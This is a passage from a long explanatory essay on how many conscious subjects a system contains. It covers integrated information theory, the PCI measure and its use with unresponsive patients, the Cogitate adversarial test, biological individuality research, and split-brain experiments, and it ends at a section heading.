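But we also cannot use the weak form to judge whether an octopus or a computer is conscious, unless we have an independent reason to think the same sign applies to them. Under the weak form, the accounts of space and time describe only what accompanies those experiences, not what they are. The exclusion rule loses its justification, because it rests on a claim about what exists. Researchers test weak IIT by comparing people who are awake with people who are asleep or under anaesthesia, and they count each person as one subject before measuring anything. The results may show when that subject is conscious, but not why the brain has one subject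 instead of two or a thousand.

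## What has been measured in human brains

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is the most successful measure to come out of research on integration and consciousness. Doctors usually judge whether a patient with a brain injury is conscious by the patient's behavior, but some conscious patients cannot move or speak. PCI tests the cortex directly, so the patient does not have to do anything.

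### A magnetic pulse and its echo

Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, calculate PCI as follows:

1. Hold a magnetic coil against the scalp and send a brief pulse, which makes neurons in the cortex underneath it fire.
2. Record the electrical response over the next 300 milliseconds with about 60 electrodes on the scalp, and average it over 150 or more pulses.
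3. Estimate which spots on the cortex responded, and when. Enter the result in a grid with a row for each spot and a column for each moment, writing 1 for a significant response and 0 for none.
4. Compress the grid with an algorithm like those that shrink computer files, and note how much is left.
5. Divide by the grid's entropy, so that the score does not simply reflect the number of 1s.

The algorithm reads the digits in order and ends each piece as soon as it forms a string that has not occurred before. Any digits left at the end count as one more piece. A varied pattern usually splits into more pieces than a repetitive one. A row of sixteen 0s splits into 2 pieces and 0101010101010101 into 3, but 0001101001000101 splits into 6 (0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101).

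PCI is low if the pulse affects only the cortex under the coil, because the grid then consists mostly of 0s. It is also low if large parts of the cortex respond in the same way, because the rows then repeat one another. When one volunteer was awake, the pulse set off a widespread and varied response, with a PCI of 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced a short local response and a stronger pulse produced a uniform wave across much of the cortex, with PCIs of 0.21 and 0.23.

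Casali and colleagues calculated PCI for 52 people in 208 sessions:

| State | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Unconscious under one of three anaesthetics | 18 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative: awake at times, but showing only reflexes | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious: some behaviour beyond reflexes | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
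| Recovered from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in: able to communicate only with the eyes | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

The highest score of any unconscious person was 0.31, and the lowest of any healthy, awake person was 0.44. Among the healthy volunteers, the pulse's strength and location on the cortex made no significant difference to the score, as long as the pulse set off a response.

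PCI also measures more than whether someone is awake or responsive. The vegetative patients had periods of wakefulness but scored as low as people under anaesthesia. One sleeper scored 0.46 and reported a dream on waking, though this is only one person. Anaesthetists' existing monitors do less well on such comparisons. According to Casali and colleagues, the monitors' widely used score from 0 to 100 varies a lot between people and drugs, and cannot reliably separate conscious from unconscious patients with brain injuries.

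### Patients who cannot answer

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, calculated PCI for 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, some of them with brain injuries. They chose the cutoff score that best separated the conscious sessions from the unconscious ones. It separated them without error, which is less impressive because they chose it to fit the same 150 people. They then applied it to patients who could not communicate, and it classed as conscious 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7 percent) and 9 of 43 vegetative patients.

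*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020) reports on another sample, studied by different researchers. By the same cutoff, 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 vegetative patients scored in the conscious range. Across the two samples, 47 of 50 minimally conscious patients and 13 of 54 vegetative patients (about a quarter) scored in that range.

Nobody can ask those 13 patients whether they were conscious. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that the nine in their sample may have a capacity for consciousness that does not show in their behaviour. Alternatively, a cortex may still respond in complex ways after consciousness has gone. Several studies have found that PCI rises with, or predicts, a patient's recovery. This fits the first explanation, but patients with a healthier cortex might both score higher and recover better, whether or not they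 were conscious when PCI was measured.

Low scores can also be misleading. If the coil is over damaged tissue, the pulse may set off no response even in a conscious patient. Researchers therefore stimulate several places and use the highest score.

Few hospitals have adopted the index so far. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as close to clinical validation. Outside groups have obtained comparable values, and repeated tests on the same person agree fairly well, but an examination can take several hours, laboratories have not agreed on how to process the recordings, and large trials across several hospitals are still needed. A faster version of the index may help. In *Parietal rTMS Induced Changes in Cortical Excitability*, it correlated strongly with scores on a standard coma scale in patients treated with magnetic stimulation (0.82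 before treatment and 0.89 after).

A reliable answer would matter most in intensive care, where families often decide whether to continue life support. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* reports that the method revealed possible signs of consciousness in one patient whom other tests had classed as vegetative. Massachusetts General Hospital's trial *Measuring Brain Complexity to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness* began in November 2024 and aims to enrol 120 patients.

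### Why nobody has computed Φ for a brain

PCI is not Φ, and nobody has calculated Φ or φ_s for any brain. The most obvious obstacle is the size of the calculation. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and the calculation is already very large for twenty on-off units. Twenty units have about a million possible states, so their table of transition probabilities has about a trillion entries. There are also about a million different sets of the units to compare, and almost 52 trillion ways to divide the full set into parts, even before choosing which signals to cut in each direction.

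Barrett and colleagues argue that, apart from the problem of size, the formulas do not give a definite value for a brain. Without one, researchers could not work out how large a shortcut's error might be.

One reason is that many quantities in the brain are continuous, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. IIT's formulas give every possible state the same probability. This works for a list of sixteen states, but not for a quantity that can take any value and has no exact upper or lower limit. Researchers can sort the voltages into a few levels, but the answer may then depend on which levels they choose, as it did for the cell whose firing scientists divided into weak and strong.

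The other reason, which already came up in the comparison of cortex and cerebellum, is that a system's next state can depend on its past as well as its present state. Suppose a neuron fires if and only if it has been silent for the last three time steps. Left alone, it fires once, stays silent for three steps, and repeats. If we know only that the neuron is silent now, the probability that it fires next depends on how we weight its possible pasts. In a recording of its activity, one in three silent steps is followed by firing, so the probability is 1/3. If we instead give equal weight to the four possible combinations of its two earlier states, only one leads to firing, so the probability is 1/4. IIT's formulas need a single number for p(next | now), and the neuron's present state does not determine one.

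Adding the missing history to the neuron's state would not be enough, because IIT also has to compare descriptions that leave it out. In 2019, Barrett and Mediano considered giving equal weight to every possible history of a system. For some systems, such as a random walk, in which each step starts from wherever the last one ended, the result never settles as the histories get longer. A supporter of IIT could ignore any description in which the past matters in this way, but would need a reason that follows from the postulates.

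Barrett and colleagues suspect the only remedy may be to calculate everything from the shape of the system's present state, without using past or future states. They would also replace the separate units with continuous fields, because the most successful theories in physics use fields to describe the world. On this view, neurons would be a scaffolding that lets a complex electromagnetic field form in the brain. The physical basis of a subject would presumably be a region of that field, and it would no longer make sense to ask exactly which cells belong to it.

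### What the proxies leave out

Researchers have related PCI to an earlier version of Φ in simulations of small networks of logic gates. PCI cannot be compared with Φ in a realistic model of a whole brain, because Φ would have no definite value there. This is why Barrett and colleagues count PCI among the proxies.

PCI reflects two of IIT's axioms. It is high only if the response is varied, which reflects information, and spreads, which reflects integration. The match is loose because IIT requires signals to make a difference in both directions across every cut, while PCI measures how far and in what pattern activity spreads from one place. A pulse to a network whose signals only fan outwards could produce a long, varied response and a high PCI, although the network's φ_s would be 0.

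The calculation does not apply exclusion, the axiom that is supposed to determine which cells form the subject. The electrodes pick up activity wherever it spreads, and the score includes neurons that contribute to the response but are not part of the subject.

PCI is also compatible with rival theories. Supporters of the global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that consciousness depends on broadcasting information across the brain, expect a conscious cortex to respond in a widespread and varied way. Still, Barrett and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone inventing PCI without some version of IIT. PCI is therefore evidence that IIT has been useful, but not that it is true.

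### A joint test of two theories

To test IIT against the workspace theory, supporters of both worked with neutral researchers to find questions on which the theories disagree, in a project known as the Cogitate Consortium. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Tononi, Koch and Dehaene are among the authors, but the neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

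The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, facing forwards, left or right. Participants pressed a button when they saw either of two targets, such as a particular face or a particular object, so half the pictures in any block belonged to categories that did not matter for the task. This helped the researchers separate seeing a picture from doing something with it. A scanner tracked blood flow in 120 participants, and sensors outside the head picked up the brain's magnetic fields in 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons.

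| Question | IIT's prediction | The workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about the picture? | Mainly at the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Category in both; orientation almost only at the back |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture is visible | A burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Lasting activity at some sites at the back; a prefrontal burst only at the start |
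| Which areas synchronise? | Areas specialised for faces or objects with early visual areas, throughout | The same specialised areas with the prefrontal cortex, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; brief prefrontal links in an additional analysis |

A computer program could tell faces from objects more than 95 percent of the time using signals from electrodes at the back of the cortex, and about 70 percent of the time using signals from prefrontal electrodes, where chance was 50 percent. It could also tell which way a face was turned using the signals from the back of the cortex, but not using the prefrontal signals, although the participants could plainly see the direction. Adding the prefrontal signals to those from the back never improved the result.

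This fits IIT, but it also fits most other theories, since the visual cortex has to process a picture whichever cells make it conscious. The consortium did not treat the prediction as critical for IIT. IIT is about what a system specifies for itself, and a program reading electrodes is an outside observer. The missing information is a bigger problem for the workspace theory. If the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, it should also carry the direction of the face. But it may broadcast only part of the experience, such as the category.

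The workspace theory's clearest failure was its prediction about what happens when a picture disappears. Participants saw the screen go blank, so the workspace should have updated, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted bursts at both the beginning and the end of the picture. The method was probably sensitive enough to detect this pattern, because the same analysis found it in ten electrodes elsewhere, mostly in visual areas, and 123 prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared.

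IIT's prediction about synchrony failed. Its supporters had expected areas specialised for faces or objects to keep firing in step with early visual areas, in fast rhythms, for as long as the picture was visible. The researchers found only brief synchrony, in slower rhythms, and most of it was a by-product of the response to the picture's appearance. They had 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, but the magnetic recordings did not show lasting synchrony either. Information about which way a face was turned also faded from the back of the cortex after half a second, though people went on seeing the face.

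IIT's formulas do not imply the prediction that failed. The theory defines integration by how units would affect one another if someone intervened, and it counts silent units as part of a subject. Neurons could affect one another in this sense without firing in step. The claim about the back of the cortex does not come from the formulas either, because nobody can calculate φ_s for the areas concerned. Ferrante and colleagues say that they tested the theories' proposals about the brain, not their mathematical core, and that supporters could change the proposals and keep the core. But Tononi and Koch agreed in advance that the absence of lasting synchrony would count against the theory, so they cannot easily treat it as irrelevant now.

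One could also object that every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment never compared seeing with not seeing. Activity that lasts as long as the picture might then reflect the picture, not the experience of it. Ferrante and colleagues answer that they were trying to refute the theories' predictions, and that a missing signal is harder to excuse when the participants saw everything clearly. That is a good reason to count the failed predictions against the theories, but the successful predictions could still reflect visual processing without consciousness.

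Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex recorded activity that tracked how long a picture was visible, and only 8 of the 53 that responded more strongly to faces did so. If activity has to last as long as the experience does, the physical basis of seeing a face may be a fairly sparse set of cells. But each electrode records from many neurons, so these counts don't show how many cells are involved. Under IIT, inactive cells would also be part of that basis.

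Supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) says of the decades-old complaint that nobody tested theories of consciousness, "The complaint has been answered, and the answer was worse." It argues that the more important lesson is about the measurements, not the theories.

### Tests still to come

*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to compare the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Animals cannot describe what they see, but researchers can record from single neurons in them far more freely than in people. Ferrante and colleagues list the lack of such recordings as a limitation of their study.

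Another group, the INTREPID consortium, plans to test a claim closer to the core of IIT, that a silent neuron contributes to an experience as long as it could fire. If so, disabling the neuron should change the experience even though the activity stays the same. The consortium plans to compare experience when neurons are inactive with experience when they are inactivated. Theories that tie experience to activity alone imply that there should be no difference.

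The test does not require calculating Φ. Its main difficulty, as Barrett and colleagues point out, is that neurons are never completely silent. Disabling them also removes a little background firing, so a small change in experience would not necessarily mean that IIT is right.

### Is IIT pseudoscience?

In June 2023, when the Cogitate researchers first presented their results in public, some press reports described IIT as a leading theory of consciousness. That September, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. Some of them developed the argument in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, under the group name IIT-Concerned. It runs roughly as follows:

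1. A theory is scientific only if experiments can test its core claims.
2. The core claim of IIT is that an experience is identical to a structure of integrated causes and effects.
3. Experiments such as Cogitate's test only additional claims, about where and when brain activity occurs.
4. No experiment could test the core claim itself.
5. So IIT is not scientific.

The critics also worry about the public taking the theory as established. It implies that a great many things are conscious to some degree, which could affect decisions about who or what has moral rights.

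Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that the dispute is a clash between two paradigms. Proponents of IIT start from experience and work out what physical systems must be like to support it, while most critics start from what brains do. In a third article, Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth argued for a science of consciousness that gets beyond such labels.

The third premise is largely right, and the consortium agrees with it. The fourth is too strong. If INTREPID disabled silent neurons and nobody's experience changed, that would be direct evidence against IIT's claim that a structure of possible causes and effects, rather than activity, determines an experience. No experiment can check how IIT applies to grids of logic gates or feedforward copies of a brain. But the replies to the unfolding argument showed that most rival theories face a similar problem, so this is a poor reason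 to single out IIT as pseudoscience.

The argument from panpsychism is weaker still. Panpsychism may be a reason to think IIT is false, but strange consequences don't make a theory unscientific, and Barrett and colleagues consider panpsychism compatible with empirical science. The word "pseudoscience" also fits IIT poorly because it suggests people who avoid tests, and IIT's supporters let neutral laboratories test predictions they had published in advance. One of the main predictions failed.

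Ferrante and colleagues judge theories by a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that a single failure rarely refutes a theory. He held that scientists can reasonably protect a theory's core by changing its additional claims, as long as the changes lead to successful new predictions. By that standard, the critics' best evidence is how little the formulas depend on data. Mayner and colleagues revised intrinsic information in 2026 although no brain measurement required it, and the revision does not require any change to the PCI or Cogitate results.

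## How many cells come to act as one organism

Biologists have long asked what makes a body one organism, a question like the one about subjects. Every animal descends from single cells that lived independently more than 600 million years ago, and each animal begins life as one cell, usually a fertilised egg. In both evolution and development, many cells came to act as one. If acting as one were enough for having one point of view, biology could help settle how many subjects there are.

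### What makes a group of cells one individual

When food runs out, amoebae of the species *Dictyostelium discoideum* crawl together in their tens of thousands and build a stalk with a ball of spores on top. About a fifth of the cells form the stalk and die. The rest become spores, which may end up somewhere with food. When researchers mix certain strains, which biologists call cheats, with ordinary amoebae, the cheats contribute fewer cells to the stalk and produce more than their share of the spores.

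Animals limit cheating mainly through shared descent. All the cells in a woman's body come from one egg and carry nearly the same genes, so a liver cell that leaves no descendants still helps copies of its genes reach the next generation through her egg cells. A mutant liver cell that multiplies at the others' expense usually dies with her, so the mutation doesn't spread through the population. The body also suppresses cheats directly. Damaged cells often destroy themselves, and immune cells kill some of those that don't. Cancer develops when these defences fail.

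Shared descent, division of labour and the suppression of cheats work well for identifying a person's body as one organism, but other cases are less clear. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) lists three properties of individuals that biologists widely accept: they can become more common by exploiting a source of energy, they respond adaptively to their environment, and their parts are tightly coordinated. Single cells can have all three, and so can whole societies. The paper therefore treats individuality as a matter of degree and allows individuals to contain other individuals. In IIT, by contrast, two subjects can never share a unit.

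### Shared signals and larger goals

The biologist Michael Levin defines a self by the goals it pursues. He means "goal" as engineers do, as a state that a feedback system keeps restoring, so a thermostat has one. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, proposes that large selves grew out of small ones roughly as follows:

1. A single cell keeps a few quantities, such as the concentration of a chemical, within the range it needs to survive.
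2. Extra chemical steps between sensing and acting give the cell a short memory. A bacterium can then compare the food around it now with the food a moment ago, and swim towards more.
3. Cells connect through gap junctions, channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next.
4. Each cell now responds to events far beyond its own surface, and connected cells respond to the same events.
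5. The feedback comes to regulate things that exist only at the scale of the group, such as the length of a limb.

The fourth step depends on gap junctions passing signals between cells without any mark of where they came from. An ordinary chemical signal arrives at a cell's surface, so the cell's machinery can treat it as coming from outside. Levin's later paper *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes a cell whose calcium level jumps after an injury. The calcium spreads through gap junctions into a neighbour, which reacts as if the injury were its own. *Bioelectric networks* calls this "owner wiping" and describes it as a partial erasure of each cell's identity.

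When signals lose the mark of which cell they came from, the cells pool information, but this alone doesn't give the group a goal. Two water tanks joined by a pipe mix their contents with no mark of origin, and they have no goal. The group also needs feedback that acts on the pooled signal. Levin adds that cells must share the right amount, because too little sharing leaves them separate and too much turns them into a uniform mass without specialised parts.

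Levin measures a self by the most distant events, in space and time, that it can detect and try to influence. By this measure, a tick's self is small, a dog's is larger, and a person's can extend into the next century. One body contains many selves because cells and organs have goals of their own. Levin contrasts this with the single self that IIT implies.

### Do groups of cells pursue goals?

Embryos give the best evidence that many cells can act as one organism, at least in Levin's sense. If an experimenter cuts an early embryo in two, each half can grow into a normal body. Tadpoles whose eyes and jaws start in the wrong places still grow into frogs with largely normal faces, because the organs move along unusual paths and stop when the arrangement is right. A developing kidney tubule normally has about ten cells around its circumference. When researchers made the cells much larger, single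 cells bent around on themselves to form a tubule of the same diameter, as one would expect if feedback regulated the diameter.

Levin's claim that electrical signals carry such goals rests largely on experiments with flatworms, which can regrow a whole body from a fragment. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms. They kept the middle pieces for three days in octanol, a drug that blocks gap junctions, then moved them to plain water. After three weeks, 25 percent of the worms had two heads, one at each end, and 72 percent looked normal. The rest had no eyes.

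The drug had also affected the normal-looking worms, although the researchers first assumed it had not. When they cut 155 of these worms again in plain water, 23 percent grew two heads. They also recut 100 of the two-headed worms, and all of them grew two heads again. Octanol leaves the tissue within about a day, so leftover drug could not have caused these later results.

Durant and colleagues found no difference between the normal-looking worms and untreated ones in tissues, the activity of key genes that distinguish head from tail, or the distribution of stem cells. The normal-looking worms did have a different pattern of voltage across the body. A drug that changes this voltage could also make two-headed worms regrow normal bodies again. The normal-looking worms had therefore stored a body plan that did not match their present body, and their genes had not changed.

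Switching off three gap junction genes also produces two-headed worms, which makes it less likely that octanol works through some other effect on cells. The voltage dye is a more serious limitation, because it showed only the outermost layers of cells, to a depth of about a twentieth of a millimetre. A simple switch with two stable states could also explain the result. Such a switch would count as a memory, and in Levin's sense it could hold a goal, but it could work without the worm's cells representing a two-headed worm.

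The evidence on cancer is more mixed. Levin argues that a cell becomes cancerous when it loses its electrical connection to its neighbours. In his view, its self shrinks from the whole body to one cell, so it treats the rest of the body as its surroundings but is no more selfish than a healthy cell. This fits a 1966 finding by Werner Loewenstein and Yoshinobu Kanno, recounted in *Gap Junction–Mediated Communication in Melanoma*, that liver cancer cells lacked the electrical coupling of normal liver cells. Mice lacking one of the proteins that form gap junctions also develop liver and lung cancer more easily after exposure to chemicals or radiation.

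An experiment from Levin's own laboratory contradicts the simple version of this account. Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015), in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, put a human cancer-causing gene into one cell of a 16-cell frog embryo. They injected two dyes, one small enough to pass through gap junctions and one too large. In all five embryos tested, the small dye spread from the tumours into normal tissue, so the tumours were still connected to it. Blocking gap junctions reduced the share of embryos with tumours by 6.6 percent when done on the tumour's side of the body and by 15.8 percent when done on the opposite side.

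Electrical communication affects cancer, even at a distance, but whether it suppresses or promotes tumours depends on the circumstances. *Coordination of innate immune responses by connexins* reports similarly mixed effects in mammals, where the proteins that form gap junctions often protect against tumours but can also help them to spread. Cancer therefore doesn't show that losing contact with neighbouring cells shrinks a self.

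According to Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin’s New Paradigm Biology* (2024), the systems biologist Johannes Jaeger thinks Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. This criticism affects the mechanism more than the general idea that cells can form a larger self, since Levin allows that chemical signals or physical forces could also bind them together.

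### Finding individuals in the data

Levin's method requires knowing what a system's goals are. Krakauer and colleagues want a procedure that would work for visitors to another planet who don't know what its living things look like. They start from measurements over time, propose a boundary between a system and its surroundings, and test it by asking how well the system's past predicts its own future. Two of their quantities are

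A* = I(next; now)

nC = I(next; surroundings | now)

where I is again mutual information. A*, or autonomy, is what the system's present state reveals about its next one. nC, or non-closure, is what the surroundings add to that.

Suppose two on-off cells, X and Y, swap states at every step, while a third unit, W, changes at random. All states are equally likely.

| Proposed individual | Autonomy, A* | Non-closure, nC |
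|---|---|---|
| X alone | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| X and Y | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| X, Y and W | 2 bits | 0 bits |

X's present state gives no information about its next state, which depends entirely on Y. Adding Y makes the system fully predictable from its own present state, and adding W doesn't improve the prediction, so the procedure correctly stops at X and Y.

This approach works less well if there is a second pair of cells that swap states, unconnected to the first. All four cells together have an autonomy of 4 bits, and in general autonomy never falls as a system grows. Krakauer and colleagues suggest looking for expansions that raise autonomy and lower non-closure. If the search starts from X, this rule stops at the first pair, because non-closure is already 0 and can't fall further. But if the search starts from X and one cell of the other pair, autonomy rises and non-closure falls until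 the system includes all four cells. The procedure would then count two individuals as one. Information closure theory, which uses related quantities, had the same difficulty with its boundaries.

It can also be unclear whether information belongs to the individual or its surroundings. If a cell and a nearby lamp always match and never change, the state of either one perfectly predicts the cell's future. Autonomy counts this bit as the cell's. A second measure that Krakauer and colleagues define counts only the information that the surroundings can't explain, so it gives the cell 0.

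*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) begins with a different problem, how to count exact copies. When a bacterium divides into two identical cells, a description of one also describes the other, so the information they contain is not enough to establish that there are two. The paper proposes intervening and measuring how much the resulting changes in one object reveal about the other. Like IIT, it bases its count on causes and effects, not just correlations.

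### Ways of reaching a common state

Cells can act together without gap junctions. The bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* glows inside a squid's light organ but not when it drifts alone in the sea. Each cell releases a signalling molecule, which builds up only where cells are crowded. Above a certain concentration, the molecule switches on the genes for producing light and for making more of the signal, so the whole population lights up at about the same time. Biologists call this quorum sensing. If each cell added 1 unit of the signal and the threshold were 1,000 units, 900 cells would stay dark and 1,100 would glow, with each cell responding only to the concentration around it.

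Thousands of cells in the heart's natural pacemaker can each produce a rhythm, and the current flowing between them synchronizes these rhythms. Groups of neurons also fire in synchrony, which is one proposed answer to the binding question. But neurons across much of the cortex also fire in synchrony during many epileptic seizures, when people often lose consciousness, so synchrony by itself is a poor sign that cells form one subject.

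Jeff Hawkins, who founded the brain research company Numenta, and his colleagues have proposed that columns in the cortex identify objects by voting. The cortex contains many thousands of columns, each a small patch of tissue running through its full depth. In their theory, every column learns its own models of whole objects. When someone reaches into a bag, for example, the column for one finger might detect a curved side, which fits a cup, a can or a ball. Another might detect a flat base, which fits a cup, a can or a book, and a third might detect a handle, which fits a cup or a pan. Long-range connections weaken the candidates that other columns don't support, and all three columns settle on the cup.

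Hawkins suggests that people are aware of the result of the vote but not of each column's guesses, which would explain why they feel one cup. But after the vote, there are still many columns that each represent a cup. Similarly, if William James's twelve men all came to think of the same word, there would still be twelve men. Agreement explains why the content is consistent, but we need a further argument to show that only one subject has it.

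### Selves in layers

Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why is anything conscious?*, offer such an argument, starting from what a living body needs. They describe an organism as a stack of adaptive layers, in which cells form organs and organs form the organism. At every layer, states of the world attract or repel the system depending on whether they help it to survive. Bennett and colleagues call this attraction and repulsion valence, and they argue that it comes before neutral descriptions. A creature would form the category of red because red things had been good or bad for it, rather than first detecting red and then learning to like it.

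As creatures become better at learning, and face pressures such as clever predators, they develop three orders of self:

- A first-order self distinguishes changes that the creature causes from those that merely happen to it. A worm with such a self would respond differently to being touched and to bumping into something.
- A second-order self includes a model of how another creature sees it, which is useful for hiding from a predator or communicating with a partner.
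- A third-order self adds another round of this modelling, and Bennett and colleagues connect it with reflective self-awareness.

They claim that a first-order self is necessary and sufficient for experience, so there is something it is like to be any organism that has one. Reporting an experience also requires a second-order self. On this account, experience without report is probably common, and a philosophical zombie, which does everything a person does but feels nothing, is impossible.

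The account gives a reason why people don't experience most of the processing in their bodies, since regulating blood sodium doesn't require a model of oneself as a cause. It also ties experience to something biologists can look for in a worm. But mathematics alone can't establish its central claim. Bennett and colleagues prove that the best learners, under their definitions, build categories from attraction and repulsion. In the proof, these are features of what a system does, so someone can accept every theorem and still doubt that being repelled must feel bad.

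### From one agent to one subject

Levin counts something as one agent if its parts work together towards the same goals. Four examples show how much this differs from having one point of view.

The woman's immune system has more than a trillion cells. They all descend from the same egg, divide up the work, usually tell her own molecules from foreign ones, and can still respond decades later to a virus she had as a child. She can feel the fever they cause but not their search for the virus, and if her immune system has an experience of its own, she doesn't share it.

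A Venus flytrap usually closes when an insect touches its trigger hairs twice within about twenty seconds, and it needs further touches before it produces much digestive fluid. Fine channels connect the insides of its cells, much as gap junctions do in animals, so it meets Levin's condition for a larger self. Levin also notes that most anaesthetics block this kind of connection in both plants and animals, and concludes that the connection is what binds a self together. But anaesthetics affect cells in many ways. Propofol, for example, works mainly by strengthening a chemical signal that inhibits neurons. When a drug stops a plant from moving, we can infer that it interrupted the plant's signals, but not whether the plant felt anything beforehand.

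Some ant colonies choose a new nest by a method like quorum sensing. Scouts lead others to a promising site, and once enough ants have gathered there, they start carrying the rest of the colony to it. The workers are mostly sisters, and few or none of them reproduce. There is a good case for calling the colony an individual by the usual biological criteria. Unlike immune cells, though, ants have brains, and each ant may itself be a subject.

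The Portuguese man o' war looks like one jellyfish but is a colony. A single egg produces a body that buds off many units, specialised for floating, catching food, digesting it or reproducing. Each unit corresponds to a whole animal in related species but cannot live independently. The colony is one individual by descent and behaviour but many by anatomy. It could contain one conscious subject, many or none, and knowing that it moves as a unit doesn't help to decide which.

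Inferring that one agent is also one subject requires a further premise, that whatever acts as one agent has one experience. Levin comes close to accepting this premise. He says that his model is about what can be observed from outside and does not explain why any function should come with experience. But he ends by asking what it feels like to be a pancreas. He argues that some networks of neurons produce experience and differ little from other networks of cells except in speed, so it is natural to suppose that organs have experience too. He suggests that a pancreas may have as much "proto-consciousness" as a simple neural network.

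The comparison with neurons is the weak point. The cerebellum is also a network of neurons, faster and far larger than anything in the pancreas, yet it seems to contribute little to a person's experience. If some networks of neurons produce experience and others don't, resembling a network of neurons is not enough to produce experience.

Bennett and colleagues accept a narrower premise, which applies only to organisms with a first-order self. This might exclude the immune system, but the man o' war would be harder to exclude. Schwitzgebel thinks that materialists are committed to something like the broad premise when the agent is complex enough, and therefore to the conclusion that the United States is conscious. Supporters of IIT reject the broad premise because they think consciousness depends on a system's causal structure, whatever the system does. They would expect an ant colony to contain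 many subjects without being one itself. Krakauer and colleagues don't need the premise, because they are counting organisms. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis Ciure and Levin, 2025) doesn't need it either, because it measures cognition by how efficiently a living system searches for solutions.

James argued that muscle fibres combine only in their pull on a tendon, which suggests why the premise is so hard to support with biological evidence. A regrown head, a new nest and a glowing light organ are also joint effects, and biologists can explain them in detail by showing how the cells or animals influence one another. An experience would have to belong to the group itself, and none of these explanations involves a group experience.

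## Split brains, joined brains and the "I"

Researchers can ask a person with a surgically divided brain what they experience, which they cannot do with an ant colony. In 1860 the psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted that cutting the corpus callosum, the broad band of fibres between the two halves of the brain, would turn one self into two. A later psychologist, William McDougall, expected his own consciousness to stay whole, and offered to have his corpus callosum cut if he ever became incurably ill. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, tells both stories and notes that nobody took up the offer.

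Surgeons began cutting the band around 1940 to stop epileptic seizures from spreading across the brain. The first patients seemed hardly changed. Schechter thinks the cuts were probably incomplete, and nobody had yet worked out how to test for the effects. In 1962 Bill Jenkins, the first patient in a new series, tried to arrange coloured blocks into a pattern. He made little progress using both hands but did well with his left hand alone.

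### The classic experiments

The brain has two halves, called hemispheres. When someone looks at the middle of a screen, signals from the left side of the screen go to the right hemisphere, and signals from the right side go to the left hemisphere. The left hemisphere mainly controls the right hand and, in most people, speech, while the right hemisphere mainly controls the left hand. In an intact brain, the corpus callosum passes information between the hemispheres.

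Schechter describes an experiment that Roger Sperry reported in 1968. A patient looked at the centre of a screen while a dollar sign flashed on the left and a question mark on the right. He said he had seen a question mark, and nothing on the left. He then closed his eyes and drew a dollar sign with his left hand, but before opening them he said he had drawn a question mark.

*Creative brains* recounts a similar test by Michael Gazzaniga, Sperry's former student. The patient's right hemisphere received a picture of a snowy scene and the left a picture of a chicken's claw. From a set of other pictures, the patient picked a shovel with the left hand and a chicken with the right. When the experimenter asked about the shovel, the patient explained that one needs it to clean out the chicken coop, instead of saying "I don't know". Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter",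 which makes up plausible reasons when it lacks the real ones.

Sperry (1977), in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness*, concluded that the operation leaves "two conscious minds or selves within the one cranium." He relied largely on what the right hemisphere can do. In two patients it understood single spoken words about as well as a typical 11-year-old and 16-year-old, only two years behind the left. Patients sometimes frowned or shook their heads at their own wrong answers, apparently because the right hemisphere had information that the left lacked. When monkeys with divided brains looked through filters that showed each hemisphere something different, one hemisphere could learn to choose circles and avoid crosses while the other learned the reverse from the same trials.

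*A divided mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes a more striking case, a boy known as P.S. Both his hemispheres could use language, though at the time only the left could speak. When the researchers asked what job he would like, he said he wanted to be a draftsman, but he spelled "automobile race" in lettered tiles with his left hand. LeDoux and colleagues called him the first split-brain patient "clearly to possess double conscious processes", which implies they found the earlier cases less clear.

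### Patients who could report both sides

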